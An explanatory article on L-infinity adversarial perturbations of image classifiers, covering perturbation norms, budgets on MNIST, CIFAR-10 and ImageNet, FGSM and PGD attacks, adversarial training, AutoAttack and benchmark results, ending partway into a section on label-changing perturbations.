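# L-infinity adversarial perturbations of images, and quantisation and thermometer encoding as defences

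## Adversarial examples and the L-infinity ball

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Researchers have studied the problem most closely in image classifiers, which are neural networks that assign a picture one label from a fixed list. An attacker can compute a change to the picture that few people would notice but that causes the classifier to output a wrong label instead of the correct one.

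The attacker is usually allowed to change every pixel value, but none by more than a fixed amount. Two of the proposed defences act on the pixel values before they reach the network. Quantisation rounds each value to one of a few allowed values. Thermometer encoding replaces each value with a binary vector in which the number of 1s grows with the value. Both were meant to leave the attacker fewer distinct changes to choose from.

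### Images as lists of numbers

A classifier receives a colour image as height × width × 3 pixel values, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. Image files commonly store each value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software then divides it by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. One step on the 8-bit scale therefore becomes 1/255, or about 0.0039.

Most experiments use one of three public datasets. MNIST has 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 values. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, such as ships and frogs, each 32 × 32 pixels, or 3,072 values. The most used version of ImageNet has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and networks commonly receive them at 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 values.

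An image x is a list of n values with correct label y, and the classifier outputs the label f(x). If f(x) = y, an image x′ close to x is an adversarial example when f(x′) ≠ y. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label. In a targeted attack, which is harder, the attacker picks a wrong label t beforehand and succeeds only if f(x′) = t.

### Three ways to measure a small change

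Early papers used different measures of how close an altered input is to the original. Attacks on trained classifiers are older than the current interest in deep networks. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, date the first publication to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues fooled spam filters by editing the text of e-mails. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, gave a general method based on gradients, the slopes that show an attacker which way to change each input value. In one demonstration, they made a linear classifier mistake a handwritten 3 for a 7. They limited the sum of all changes to 5,000 grey levels, an average of 6.4 for each of the 784 pixels, but the attacker could distribute the changes unevenly.

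The name "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who worked on deep networks and set no limit in advance. They looked for the smallest change r, in ordinary Euclidean length, that would produce a chosen label:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = t and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ.

For one small MNIST network, adversarial changes with a root-mean-square size of 0.058 per pixel reduced accuracy on the training images to 0%. Larger random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, caused no errors, so the direction of the change evidently mattered more than its size.

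In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) measured a perturbation by its L-infinity norm, the largest absolute change to any value in the image. This measure has since become standard. They based the choice on the precision of the data. An 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no good reason to treat two inputs differently if they differ by less than that in every value. A bound on the L-infinity norm is the natural way to write this condition because it limits the change to each value separately.

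For a perturbation δ = x′ − x, the three measures now in common use are:

- L-infinity: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, the largest absolute change made to any single pixel value.
- L2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²), the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation.
- L0: ‖δ‖₀, the number of places where δ is not zero. For colour images Serban and colleagues count pixels and not values, so a pixel with all three colours altered counts once.

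*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) groups attacks by these same three distances, which can rank perturbations very differently. The following example uses a four-pixel greyscale image with values (0.20, 0.40, 0.60, 0.80) and three perturbations, named for how they would look.

| Perturbation | δ | L-infinity | L2 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haze | (+0.03, −0.03, +0.03, −0.03) | 0.03 | 0.06 | 4 |
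| Speck | (+0.06, 0, 0, 0) | 0.06 | 0.06 | 1 |
| Blot | (+0.50, 0, 0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

The haze and the speck are the same size under L2. The speck and the blot are the same size under L0, although the blot turns a dark pixel into a light one. Only the haze, of the perturbations in the table, falls within an L-infinity limit of 0.031. This limit describes an attacker who can change every pixel, but only slightly.

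### The ball and its size

Fix a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed per pixel value. The L-infinity ball around x is the set of all valid images within that budget:

B(x, ε) = { x′ : 0 ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ 1 and |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i }.

The L-infinity ball is a box, because each value can vary independently within its own interval, from max(0, xᵢ − ε) to min(1, xᵢ + ε). The cut-off at 0 and 1, called clipping, is needed because an image file cannot hold a pixel darker than black or lighter than white. Biggio et al. and Szegedy et al. had already imposed the same restriction on their attacks. The box shape lets a program check one value at a time whether an image is in the ball, and bring an outside image back in by clipping each value to its interval.

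Suppose now that the perturbed image must again be an 8-bit image, and let ε = 8/255. A value of 100 may become anything from 92 to 108, which is 17 possibilities. A value of 250 has only 14, from 242 to 255, and a value of 0 has 9. A CIFAR-10 image whose values all lie at least eight steps from the ends of the range therefore has

17³⁰⁷² ≈ 10³⁷⁸⁰

variants in its ball, the original included. Clipping reduces the number without making it manageable: an image made up only of 0s and 255s would still have 9³⁰⁷², or about 10²⁹³¹.

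Neither an attacker nor a defender who wants to prove the ball safe can search such a set by trying every member. Most attacks compute with real numbers between 0 and 1, where the ball is a continuous region, so the count above applies only once the result is stored as an ordinary 8-bit image file. Rounding to fewer levels reduces the count further, but that does not by itself make the ball safer, because the attacker needs only one misclassified image in it.

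The geometry of the box has another consequence. A perturbation that uses the full budget at every value has the L2 length

√(n · ε²) = ε√n.

For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the corners of the L-infinity ball are at an L2 distance of 1.74 from the original image. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, sets the L2 limit for the same dataset at 0.5, so the corners are about three and a half times as far out as that limit. Neither ball contains the other, though, because the L2 limit allows an attacker to change a single value by 0.5, which is far more than 8/255.

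### What the attacker knows

The L-infinity ball limits how an attacker may change the image. Attacks also differ in what the attacker is assumed to know about the classifier. In a white-box attack, the setting RobustBench assumes, the attacker knows the model, its weights and the defence, and so can compute gradients through the real system. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines a black-box attack as one in which the attacker can only observe the model's outputs.

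In a transfer attack, an attacker without access to the target's weights computes a perturbation on another model and tries it on the target. Biggio and colleagues tested this on detectors of malicious PDF files. Their attacker trained a substitute classifier on 100 files labelled by the target and, without further refinement, evaded the target only slightly less often than an attacker with full knowledge.

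Adversarial examples can transfer much less reliably between image networks. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial digits for one small network and fed them to a somewhat larger one, which misclassified 6.6% of them. The smaller network misclassified 20.3% of the digits made for the larger one. The error was 100% on the network the digits were made for. A defence that withstands transferred perturbations may therefore still fail against an attacker who has the weights.

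### Clean and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test images for which the model predicts the correct label at every point in the L-infinity ball around the image. Each ball contains the original image, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

Robust accuracy is much harder to measure than clean accuracy, because an image counts only if the model correctly classifies all 10³⁷⁸⁰ images in the ball around it. Croce and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which means that no efficient general method is known. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images that are still classified correctly. This gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might find errors that this one missed. Certified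 methods give a lower bound, often a very loose one, by proving that some balls contain no misclassified images.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues published results showing how far apart such upper bounds can be. They defended a CIFAR-10 network by adversarial training, which means training it on perturbed images that an attack generates afresh during training. They then attacked it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes small steps that raise the model's error measure, returning to the ball after each one. The network and the budget of 8/255 stayed the same throughout.

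| Attack on the defended network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 87.3% |
| PGD, transferred from an undefended copy | 86.0% |
| PGD, transferred from another defended copy | 64.2% |
| White-box PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| White-box PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

Anyone who ran only the transfer attack from the undefended copy would have thought the network almost immune. The table shows only that robust accuracy is at most 45.8%.

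Croce and colleagues use AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, to make results comparable. Each attack runs only on the images for which the earlier ones failed. They exclude some models from the leaderboard, including those that quantise their inputs, because rounding has zero gradient and standard attacks therefore fail whether or not the model is robust.

AutoAttack usually reduces an undefended network's accuracy to zero. In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), this happened at ε = 0.031 to two face classifiers with clean accuracies of 95.8% and 95.0%. Defended models are far more robust but less accurate on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 98 defended CIFAR-10 models. The most robust has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, while the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% on clean images. A robust accuracy of 100%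 may not be a sensible goal. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates from a small study with human subjects that people can classify at most about 90% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, because some of those images no longer show what their labels say.

### The customary budgets

The usual budget depends on the dataset. For MNIST it is 0.3, the value Mądry and colleagues used. Their laboratory set the same budget for a public competition to break their model, and Sharma and Chen (2017) describe the competition in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*. The usual budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. RobustBench uses these values, and Bunzel's comparison of July 2026 still uses both.

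| Dataset | Values per image (n) | Budget ε | 8-bit choices per value, away from the ends | Most 8-bit images in a ball | Greatest L2 length (ε√n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.3 | 153 | about 10¹⁷¹³ | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 17 | about 10³⁷⁸⁰ | 1.74 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 4/255 | 9 | about 10¹⁴³⁶⁴⁰ | 6.09 |

All three budgets exceed the changes covered by the precision argument that Goodfellow and colleagues used to introduce the L-infinity bound. That argument applies only to changes smaller than one 8-bit step, while the budgets allow changes of up to four, eight and 76 steps. Croce and colleagues instead justify such limits by arguing that the true label should stay the same within them.

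The choice of perturbation budget is fairly easy to justify for MNIST. Goodfellow and colleagues, who used 0.25, pointed out that each pixel roughly represents "ink" or "no ink", so people can still read a digit after large changes. Budgets above 0.5 are too large because, as Mądry and colleagues observed, an attacker can then turn any image uniform grey, which no classifier could label correctly. The choice is more open to dispute for photographs, and *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) criticises 8/255 on CIFAR-10 as unrealistically strong.

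Papers write the budget either as a decimal on the 0 to 1 scale or as a number of 8-bit steps. Mądry and colleagues use both in one paper, with an ε of 0.3 for MNIST and 8, meaning 8/255, for CIFAR-10. *Auto-ART* (2026) gives the same budget in both forms, as 0.031 and 8/255, but these are not quite equal. Multiplied by 255, 0.031 gives about 7.9, so an attacker who had to produce an 8-bit image could change each value by at most seven steps. That leaves 15 choices per value, compared with 17 under 8/255. The difference hardly matters for an attack that computes with real numbers.

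Older figures need more care because some refer to data on a different scale. The ε of 0.1 that Goodfellow and colleagues report for CIFAR-10 applies to preprocessed images with a standard deviation of about 0.5. Their ε of 0.007 for ImageNet corresponds to one 8-bit step after the network converts the pixel values.

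## How the perturbation budget governs attack success

Changing one pixel value by 8/255 has almost no effect on a classifier. An attacker with that budget succeeds by changing thousands of values at once, each in the direction that helps the attack. This is clearest in a linear classifier, because its response to any perturbation is easy to calculate.

### Many small changes add up

A linear classifier multiplies every pixel value by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and chooses between two labels by the sign of the total:

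s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b.

A perturbation δ shifts this score by Σ wᵢδᵢ. No δᵢ may exceed ε in absolute value, so

|s(x + δ) − s(x)| ≤ ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁.

If each pixel can change by at most ε, a linear score w·x can shift by at most ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the L1 norm of w, the sum of its absolute weights. The attacker reaches this bound by setting δᵢ = ε · sign(wᵢ) to raise the score, or δᵢ = −ε · sign(wᵢ) to lower it. Clipping the perturbed pixels to their valid range can keep the shift below the bound.

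Take a CIFAR-10 image with its 3,072 values, let every weight be +0.01 or −0.01, and set ε to 8/255. Each changed value contributes only about 0.0003 to the score, but 3,072 contributions of the same sign amount to

3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

Now suppose the attacker changes every value by the same amount but tosses a coin for each direction. Most of the contributions cancel. The average shift is zero, and its standard deviation is

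√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017.

The chosen signs therefore have about 55 (√3,072) times the effect of a typical set of random ones. The ratio is 28 for an MNIST image and 388 for an ImageNet image of the usual size. With weights of unequal size, it is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which is at most √n. This difference in effect is why the random noise that Szegedy and colleagues added to digits did no harm, while smaller computed changes ruined the network's accuracy.

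The bound also gives the exact budget at which an attack on each image succeeds. If a correctly classified image has a score of 0.5, the attacker has to shift the score by 0.5 to reach the other label. That takes a budget of 0.5/‖w‖₁ = 0.5/30.72 ≈ 0.016, or just over four 8-bit steps. A budget of 4/255 can shift the score by at most 0.48, which is too little to change the label, but 5/255 can shift it by 0.60, which is enough. With random signs at 8/255, the label would change only if the shift in the score were almost 29 standard deviations from its average.

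Goodfellow and colleagues showed that if a linear classifier takes n pixel values and its weights have an average absolute value of m, a perturbation with budget ε can move its score by εmn. The shift therefore grows with the number of pixel values even when ε stays fixed. If the weights shrink in proportion to 1/√n, which keeps the effect of random noise constant, the adversarial shift still grows with √n. Goodfellow and colleagues also trained a linear classifier (logistic regression) to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the clean digits and 99% of the digits perturbed with ε = 0.25.

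### The fast gradient sign method

A neural network is not linear, but over a short distance its behaviour may be close to linear. Let L(x, y) be the loss, the error measure that training reduces, which is large when the network gives the correct label y a low probability. For a small perturbation,

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + Σ gᵢδᵢ,

where gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to pixel value i. The slopes now play the part of the weights, and the best perturbation within the budget is

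δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs one gradient, which takes about as much computation as one training step on the image. The method uses only the signs of the slopes, so a value with a barely measurable slope moves by the full ε, just as one with a steep slope does. Wiyatno and colleagues note that the attacker then clips the result to valid pixel values.

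At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, the method caused a maxout network to misclassify 89.4% of the digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Mądry and colleagues later attacked a convolutional network at ε = 0.3 and reduced its accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%.

Goodfellow and colleagues took such results as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Many networks are piecewise linear, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counts exactly how many linear pieces lie between an image and its perturbed copy. The two were on different pieces, and the path in the FGSM direction crossed more pieces than a path in a random direction. This refutes the strict version of the linear explanation, which predicts that both lie on the same piece. FGSM still works, however, as long as the gradient at the original image points roughly the right way at a distance of ε. According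 to Mądry and colleagues, FGSM often finds nearly the same examples as a stronger attack when ε is small, but successful perturbations become less related to the original gradient as ε grows. The linear argument is therefore a good guide only for small budgets.

### Projected gradient descent

The obvious remedy for large budgets is to take several small steps and compute the gradient again after each. PGD does this, in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard:

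1. Start at a random point in the L-infinity ball, by adding to each pixel value a random number between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every value by a fixed step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Project the image back into the ball: return any value that is now more than ε from its original to the nearest permitted value.
5. Clip every value to the range from 0 to 1.
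6. Repeat from item 2 for a set number of steps.
7. Restart from a new random point if time allows, and count the attack as successful if any run produces a wrong label.

In one line, with Π for the projection and clipping together,

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)) ).

With a budget of 8, a pixel whose 8-bit value is 250 can range from 242 to 255. If an attack with steps of 2 randomly starts this pixel at 252 and the slope is positive, the first step raises it to 254 and the second to 256, which clipping reduces to 255. The pixel stays at 255 until changes elsewhere in the image reverse the slope, and then it moves down to 253. FGSM cannot make such corrections because it fixes every direction at the start.

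Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST, and seven steps of 2/255 to train on CIFAR-10. Their defended MNIST network shows what extra computation buys the attacker at ε = 0.3:

| Attack on the defended MNIST network | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 800 | 90.4% |
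| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

An attack using 2,000 gradients lowered accuracy by 6.3 percentage points more than an attack using one. The difference was larger, 10.3 points, on the defended CIFAR-10 network, where accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps.

Gradient steps can end at a local maximum, where every small move lowers the loss even though another image in the ball has a higher loss. To find out how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many points far apart in the ball, but the final losses were almost the same, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other attack based on gradients alone would find images with much higher loss than PGD does. The experiment cannot rule out a rare point with much higher loss that gradient steps seldom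 reach.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for network weights θ that make the average loss small on the training images. Mądry and colleagues instead asked for weights that make the loss small on the worst image in each ball:

min over θ of the average of [ max over x′ in B(x, ε) of L(θ, x′, y) ].

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem and the outer minimisation is the defender's. If the solution has a small enough loss, no image in any of the balls around the training images fools the network, even under attacks invented later, but test images need a separate check.

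For logistic regression the inner problem has an exact solution. Write the label as y = +1 or −1, so that the ordinary loss is log(1 + e^(−y·s(x))). The attacker can lower y·s(x) by at most ε‖w‖₁, and the worst-case loss is

log(1 + e^(ε‖w‖₁ − y·s(x))).

Training on this loss favours a small ‖w‖₁, much as an ordinary penalty on large weights would. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that, unlike that penalty, the term sits inside the loss, so it loses its effect once the classifier is right by a wide margin.

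Deep networks have no such formula, so in each training step the defender approximates the worst case with an attack and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss there. Under Danskin's theorem, this adjustment is in the right direction to reduce the worst-case loss if the attack has found the true maximum and the loss is smooth. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues.

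Adversarial training is older than its min-max formulation. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on an equal mixture of clean digits and freshly generated FGSM examples, which reduced its error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Control networks trained on digits with random noise of the same maximum size still misclassified between 86% and 90% of the FGSM examples. As the coin-toss calculation shows, random noise hardly changes the score, so a network learns almost nothing from it about the worst case.

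A network with 17.9% error against FGSM can have a higher error against a better attack. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large budget learned to recognise the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces and had no resistance to PGD. Training on PGD examples avoided this but needed much larger networks. Small networks trained this way assigned every image to the same class, although they became accurate classifiers with ordinary training. The large CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training (see the table in the previous section).

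Training with PGD also takes more compute. With the usual ten attack steps, each training step takes about nine times as much as an ordinary one, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Many researchers have therefore returned to one-step attacks and tried to prevent the failure, now known as catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) gives results for a CIFAR-10 network trained separately for each budget, with plain FGSM and with lᵖ-FGSM, a modified one-step attack. The robust accuracies were measured with AutoAttack.

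| Budget | FGSM training: clean | FGSM training: robust | lᵖ-FGSM training: clean | lᵖ-FGSM training: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 90.81% | 74.72% | 89.02% | 76.14% |
| 4/255 | 87.86% | 61.58% | 85.71% | 62.12% |
| 8/255 | 84.89% | 0.00% | 79.81% | 42.43% |

At 2/255 and 4/255 the plain method is nearly as good as the modified one, as the linear argument suggests. At 8/255 the plain method fails completely, but its clean accuracy is still higher than the modified method's, so clean accuracy does not reveal the failure. Whether a training run fails can also depend on chance. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) starts from a fast method that collapses in about half of its training runs at 8/255. With an added safeguard, all four runs succeeded and reached an average robust accuracy of 50.45% on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a small network.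 Only a multi-step method did better in that comparison, and it took several times as much computation.

### Robust accuracy as a function of the budget

The critical budget of a correctly classified image is the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify it. For the linear classifier above, it was s(x)/‖w‖₁. Robust accuracy at ε, written R(ε), is the share of test images whose critical budget is larger than ε. For a fixed model, R(ε) has three properties that no experiment can contradict.

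- R(0) is the clean accuracy, because a ball of size zero contains only the original image.
- R(ε) never rises. A ball with a larger budget contains every ball with a smaller one around the same image, so an adversarial example at 4/255 is also available at 8/255.
- R(0.5) is no better than chance. At this budget the attacker can turn every image the same grey. The model must give the grey image a single label, and only test images with that label can survive. With ten equally common classes this leaves at most 10%, and with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet 0.1%.

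Measured accuracy that rises as ε grows, or stays high beyond ε = 0.5, is a sign that the attack failed, for instance because the model's gradients were useless to it. Mądry and colleagues mention a paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, where an attack could turn every image the same grey and so fool any classifier on most of the test set.

Ordinary models lose almost all their accuracy at the smallest budgets. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) tests ImageNet classifiers at four increasing budgets. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of MobileNet, a small network for phones, from 71.9% on clean images to 7.8% at the smallest budget and 0.0% at the next. VGG16, an older and larger network, fell from 71.6% to 16.7% and then to 0.5%. PGD with 40 steps left both networks with higher accuracy (16.7% for MobileNet and 26.3% for VGG16 at the smallest budget), so measured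 accuracy depends on the choice of attack even at small budgets.

Adversarial training makes attack success rise more slowly as the budget grows. The networks of Mądry and colleagues did at least as well at every smaller budget as at the one used in training, because any perturbation allowed under a smaller budget is also allowed under a larger one. They were not trained against larger perturbations, and the accuracy of the MNIST network dropped sharply soon after its training budget of 0.3. For CIFAR-10, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports AutoAttack results at unusually large budgets. Networks trained with ten-step PGD had a robust accuracy of 46.95% at 8/255, 33.30% at 12/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. The last figure is little evidence of robustness, because a model that assigns every image to the same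 class scores 10% at any budget.

As the perturbation budget grows, the accuracy curves of ordinary and adversarially trained models cross. In the model list that Croce and colleagues publish with RobustBench, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and the most robust network has 93.68%. At the usual budget of 8/255, the ordinary network's accuracy is 0.00% and the robust one's is 73.71%. The robust network overtakes the ordinary one somewhere between these budgets, probably at a small fraction of 8/255, but a result at a single budget cannot show where. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) therefore reports robust accuracy at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, which is better than the customary single number and takes only four runs of the attack.

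### AutoAttack

PGD has settings, such as the step size, the number of steps and the number of restarts, and a researcher who chooses them badly will overestimate the robustness of a defence. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack to remove these choices. Its four attacks have the same settings for every model and dataset:

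- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It raises cross-entropy, the usual training loss.
- Targeted APGD-DLR uses the same steps but a different loss, which compares the network's scores for the labels and does not change if all of them are multiplied by a constant. It aims at nine wrong labels in turn.
- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that leads to each of nine wrong labels.
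- Square Attack changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help. It uses no gradients and may query the model 5,000 times per image.

Using several attacks matters because two with similar success rates may succeed on different images. Croce and colleagues give a small example with 50 CIFAR-10 images and a defended network. The network classified 46 of them correctly before any attack. APGD-CE made it misclassify 19 of those, and a version of APGD-DLR added one more. Accuracy was 52% after both attacks, compared with 58% after an ordinary PGD attack on the same images.

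The difference between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack varies widely between models. RobustBench lists a CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues at 44.04% under AutoAttack, not far below the accuracy they measured with PGD, so their conjecture about PGD has held up well in this case. But for the network trained with lᵖ-FGSM at 8/255, *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports 51.31% under PGD with 50 steps and 42.43% under AutoAttack. Anyone comparing robust accuracies from different papers should check that the attack was the same.

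AutoAttack is a minimum standard, and an attack designed for a particular defence may succeed more often. Croce and colleagues invite such results for their leaderboard, especially where AutoAttack warns that its robust accuracy figure may be too high. Besides models without useful gradients, they exclude models whose output may vary for the same image and models that solve an optimisation problem while classifying.

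Some researchers still prefer simpler tests than AutoAttack. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which compares image classifiers on many qualities besides accuracy, combines FGSM and PGD and cites the complaint that AutoAttack's perturbations are easy to detect. Checking its results against AutoAttack led to the same conclusions about training methods and architectures in nearly all cases. A simple attack may therefore be enough to rank ordinary models, but not to establish how robust a defended model is.

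### The best results so far

Progress on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has been slow but steady. The following table uses data from RobustBench as of late 2020 and from the later model list by Croce and colleagues. The numbers in a network's name give its depth in layers and its width relative to a standard network.

| Year | Network | Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
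| 2017 | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | Unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | Additional photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | Synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | Synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |

All five networks rely on adversarial training, and most of the gain came from more data and larger networks. The 2024 network, by Bartoldson and colleagues, still leads the list. Bunzel gives 75.28% for the most robust model, MeanSparse, which is another network from 2024. Croce and colleagues list it at 73.10%, probably because Bunzel used the plain AutoAttack result, while RobustBench shows the lowest accuracy that any accepted attack has produced. Both figures are upper bounds on the network's robust accuracy, so the lower one is the better estimate. No model on either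 list is newer than 2024, although Bunzel's comparison dates from July 2026.

On ImageNet at 4/255, the top-ranked model is a Swin-L, a large vision transformer, with 78.62% clean and 59.68% robust accuracy. Another Swin-L has 59.56% robust accuracy, and the best convolutional network, a ConvNeXt-L, has 58.48%. In 2020 the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 on the list had 34.96%. An ordinary ResNet-50 has 76.52% clean and 0.00% robust accuracy.

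Robust models are still less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks. In Bunzel's study, they lose on average 7.6 percentage points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. MixedNUTS avoids part of this loss by combining the outputs of a robust and an ordinary network, and reaches 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

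The image encoders in many vision-language models descend from CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with a short text for each possible label. An attacker can compute gradients through that comparison as with any other classifier, so the same curve R(ε) applies. Tests with random or natural disturbances are a poor substitute for measuring this curve. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) includes results for CLIP-type encoders on ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with added noise, blur, fog and similar faults, but such results may not carry over to worst-case perturbations. For example, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network on Croce and colleagues' list correctly classifies 73.46% of images with faults of this kind but none of the images that AutoAttack perturbs.

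Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far more computation could raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They then fitted the loss, which combined performance on clean and on attacked images, with a formula of the form

loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images and the other letters are constants. B and E depend on the quality of the images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains however large they become.

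The fit implied that the previous record holder was too large for its training budget. A network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, trained with the same amount of computation on more images, reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger network. The new record of 73.71% came from training on 500 million images.

The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited synthetic images as good as real ones, partly because some of the attacked images mislead people too. Getting close to that limit by scale alone would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024. The exact figures are not very reliable, because the estimate extends the curve about a billionfold beyond the largest training run used to fit it and covers only one family of networks on one dataset. The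 record has risen by three points since 2023, at great cost. This is consistent with the broader conclusion that larger networks and more data will not solve the problem without better methods.

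## What the L-infinity budget does and does not measure

The case for testing a defence inside an L-infinity ball rests on three premises:

- A change of at most ε per pixel value leaves the true label as it was.
- A model that errs after such a change has a defect.
- Robustness inside the ball tells us something about robustness to real attackers.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people can label only about 90% of attacked CIFAR-10 images, which conflicts with the claim about labels. Each premise is partly true, and the exceptions affect what robust accuracy means.

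### How visible a perturbation is

Researchers often treat ε as a measure of visibility, and experiments with human viewers roughly support this. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), volunteers compared original and perturbed face photographs in pairs and tried to identify the perturbed one. They failed 65% of the time at 4/255, 39% at 8/255 and 12% at 16/255. Guessing would fail half the time, so they did only a little better than chance at 8/255 but much better at 16/255. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* likewise reports that people almost always missed the smallest perturbations.

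The threshold for noticing a perturbation depends on the medium. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which attacks classifiers of voting marks, treats perturbations as unnoticeable up to about 8/255 on a screen but up to 16/255 on paper. For *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six election security experts examined physical examples and also chose 16/255 by majority vote.

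Attacks with the same budget also differ in visibility, because visibility depends on the pattern of the changes as well as their size. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten participants each saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks at 16/255, and picked the 20 that looked most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from one attack and about 30% of those from two others.

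A visible perturbation can leave an image's correct label unchanged, since a grainy picture of a frog still shows a frog. Separate experiments are needed to test whether a perturbation changes the correct label.

### Changes within the budget that alter the label

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied the reverse of the usual adversarial example. In an invariance-based adversarial example, people see a different class after the change, but the model keeps its old answer. If O(x) is the label that people give to x, the conditions are

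f(x′) = f(x), O(x′) ≠ O(x) and ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε,

and x′ must still look like some class.

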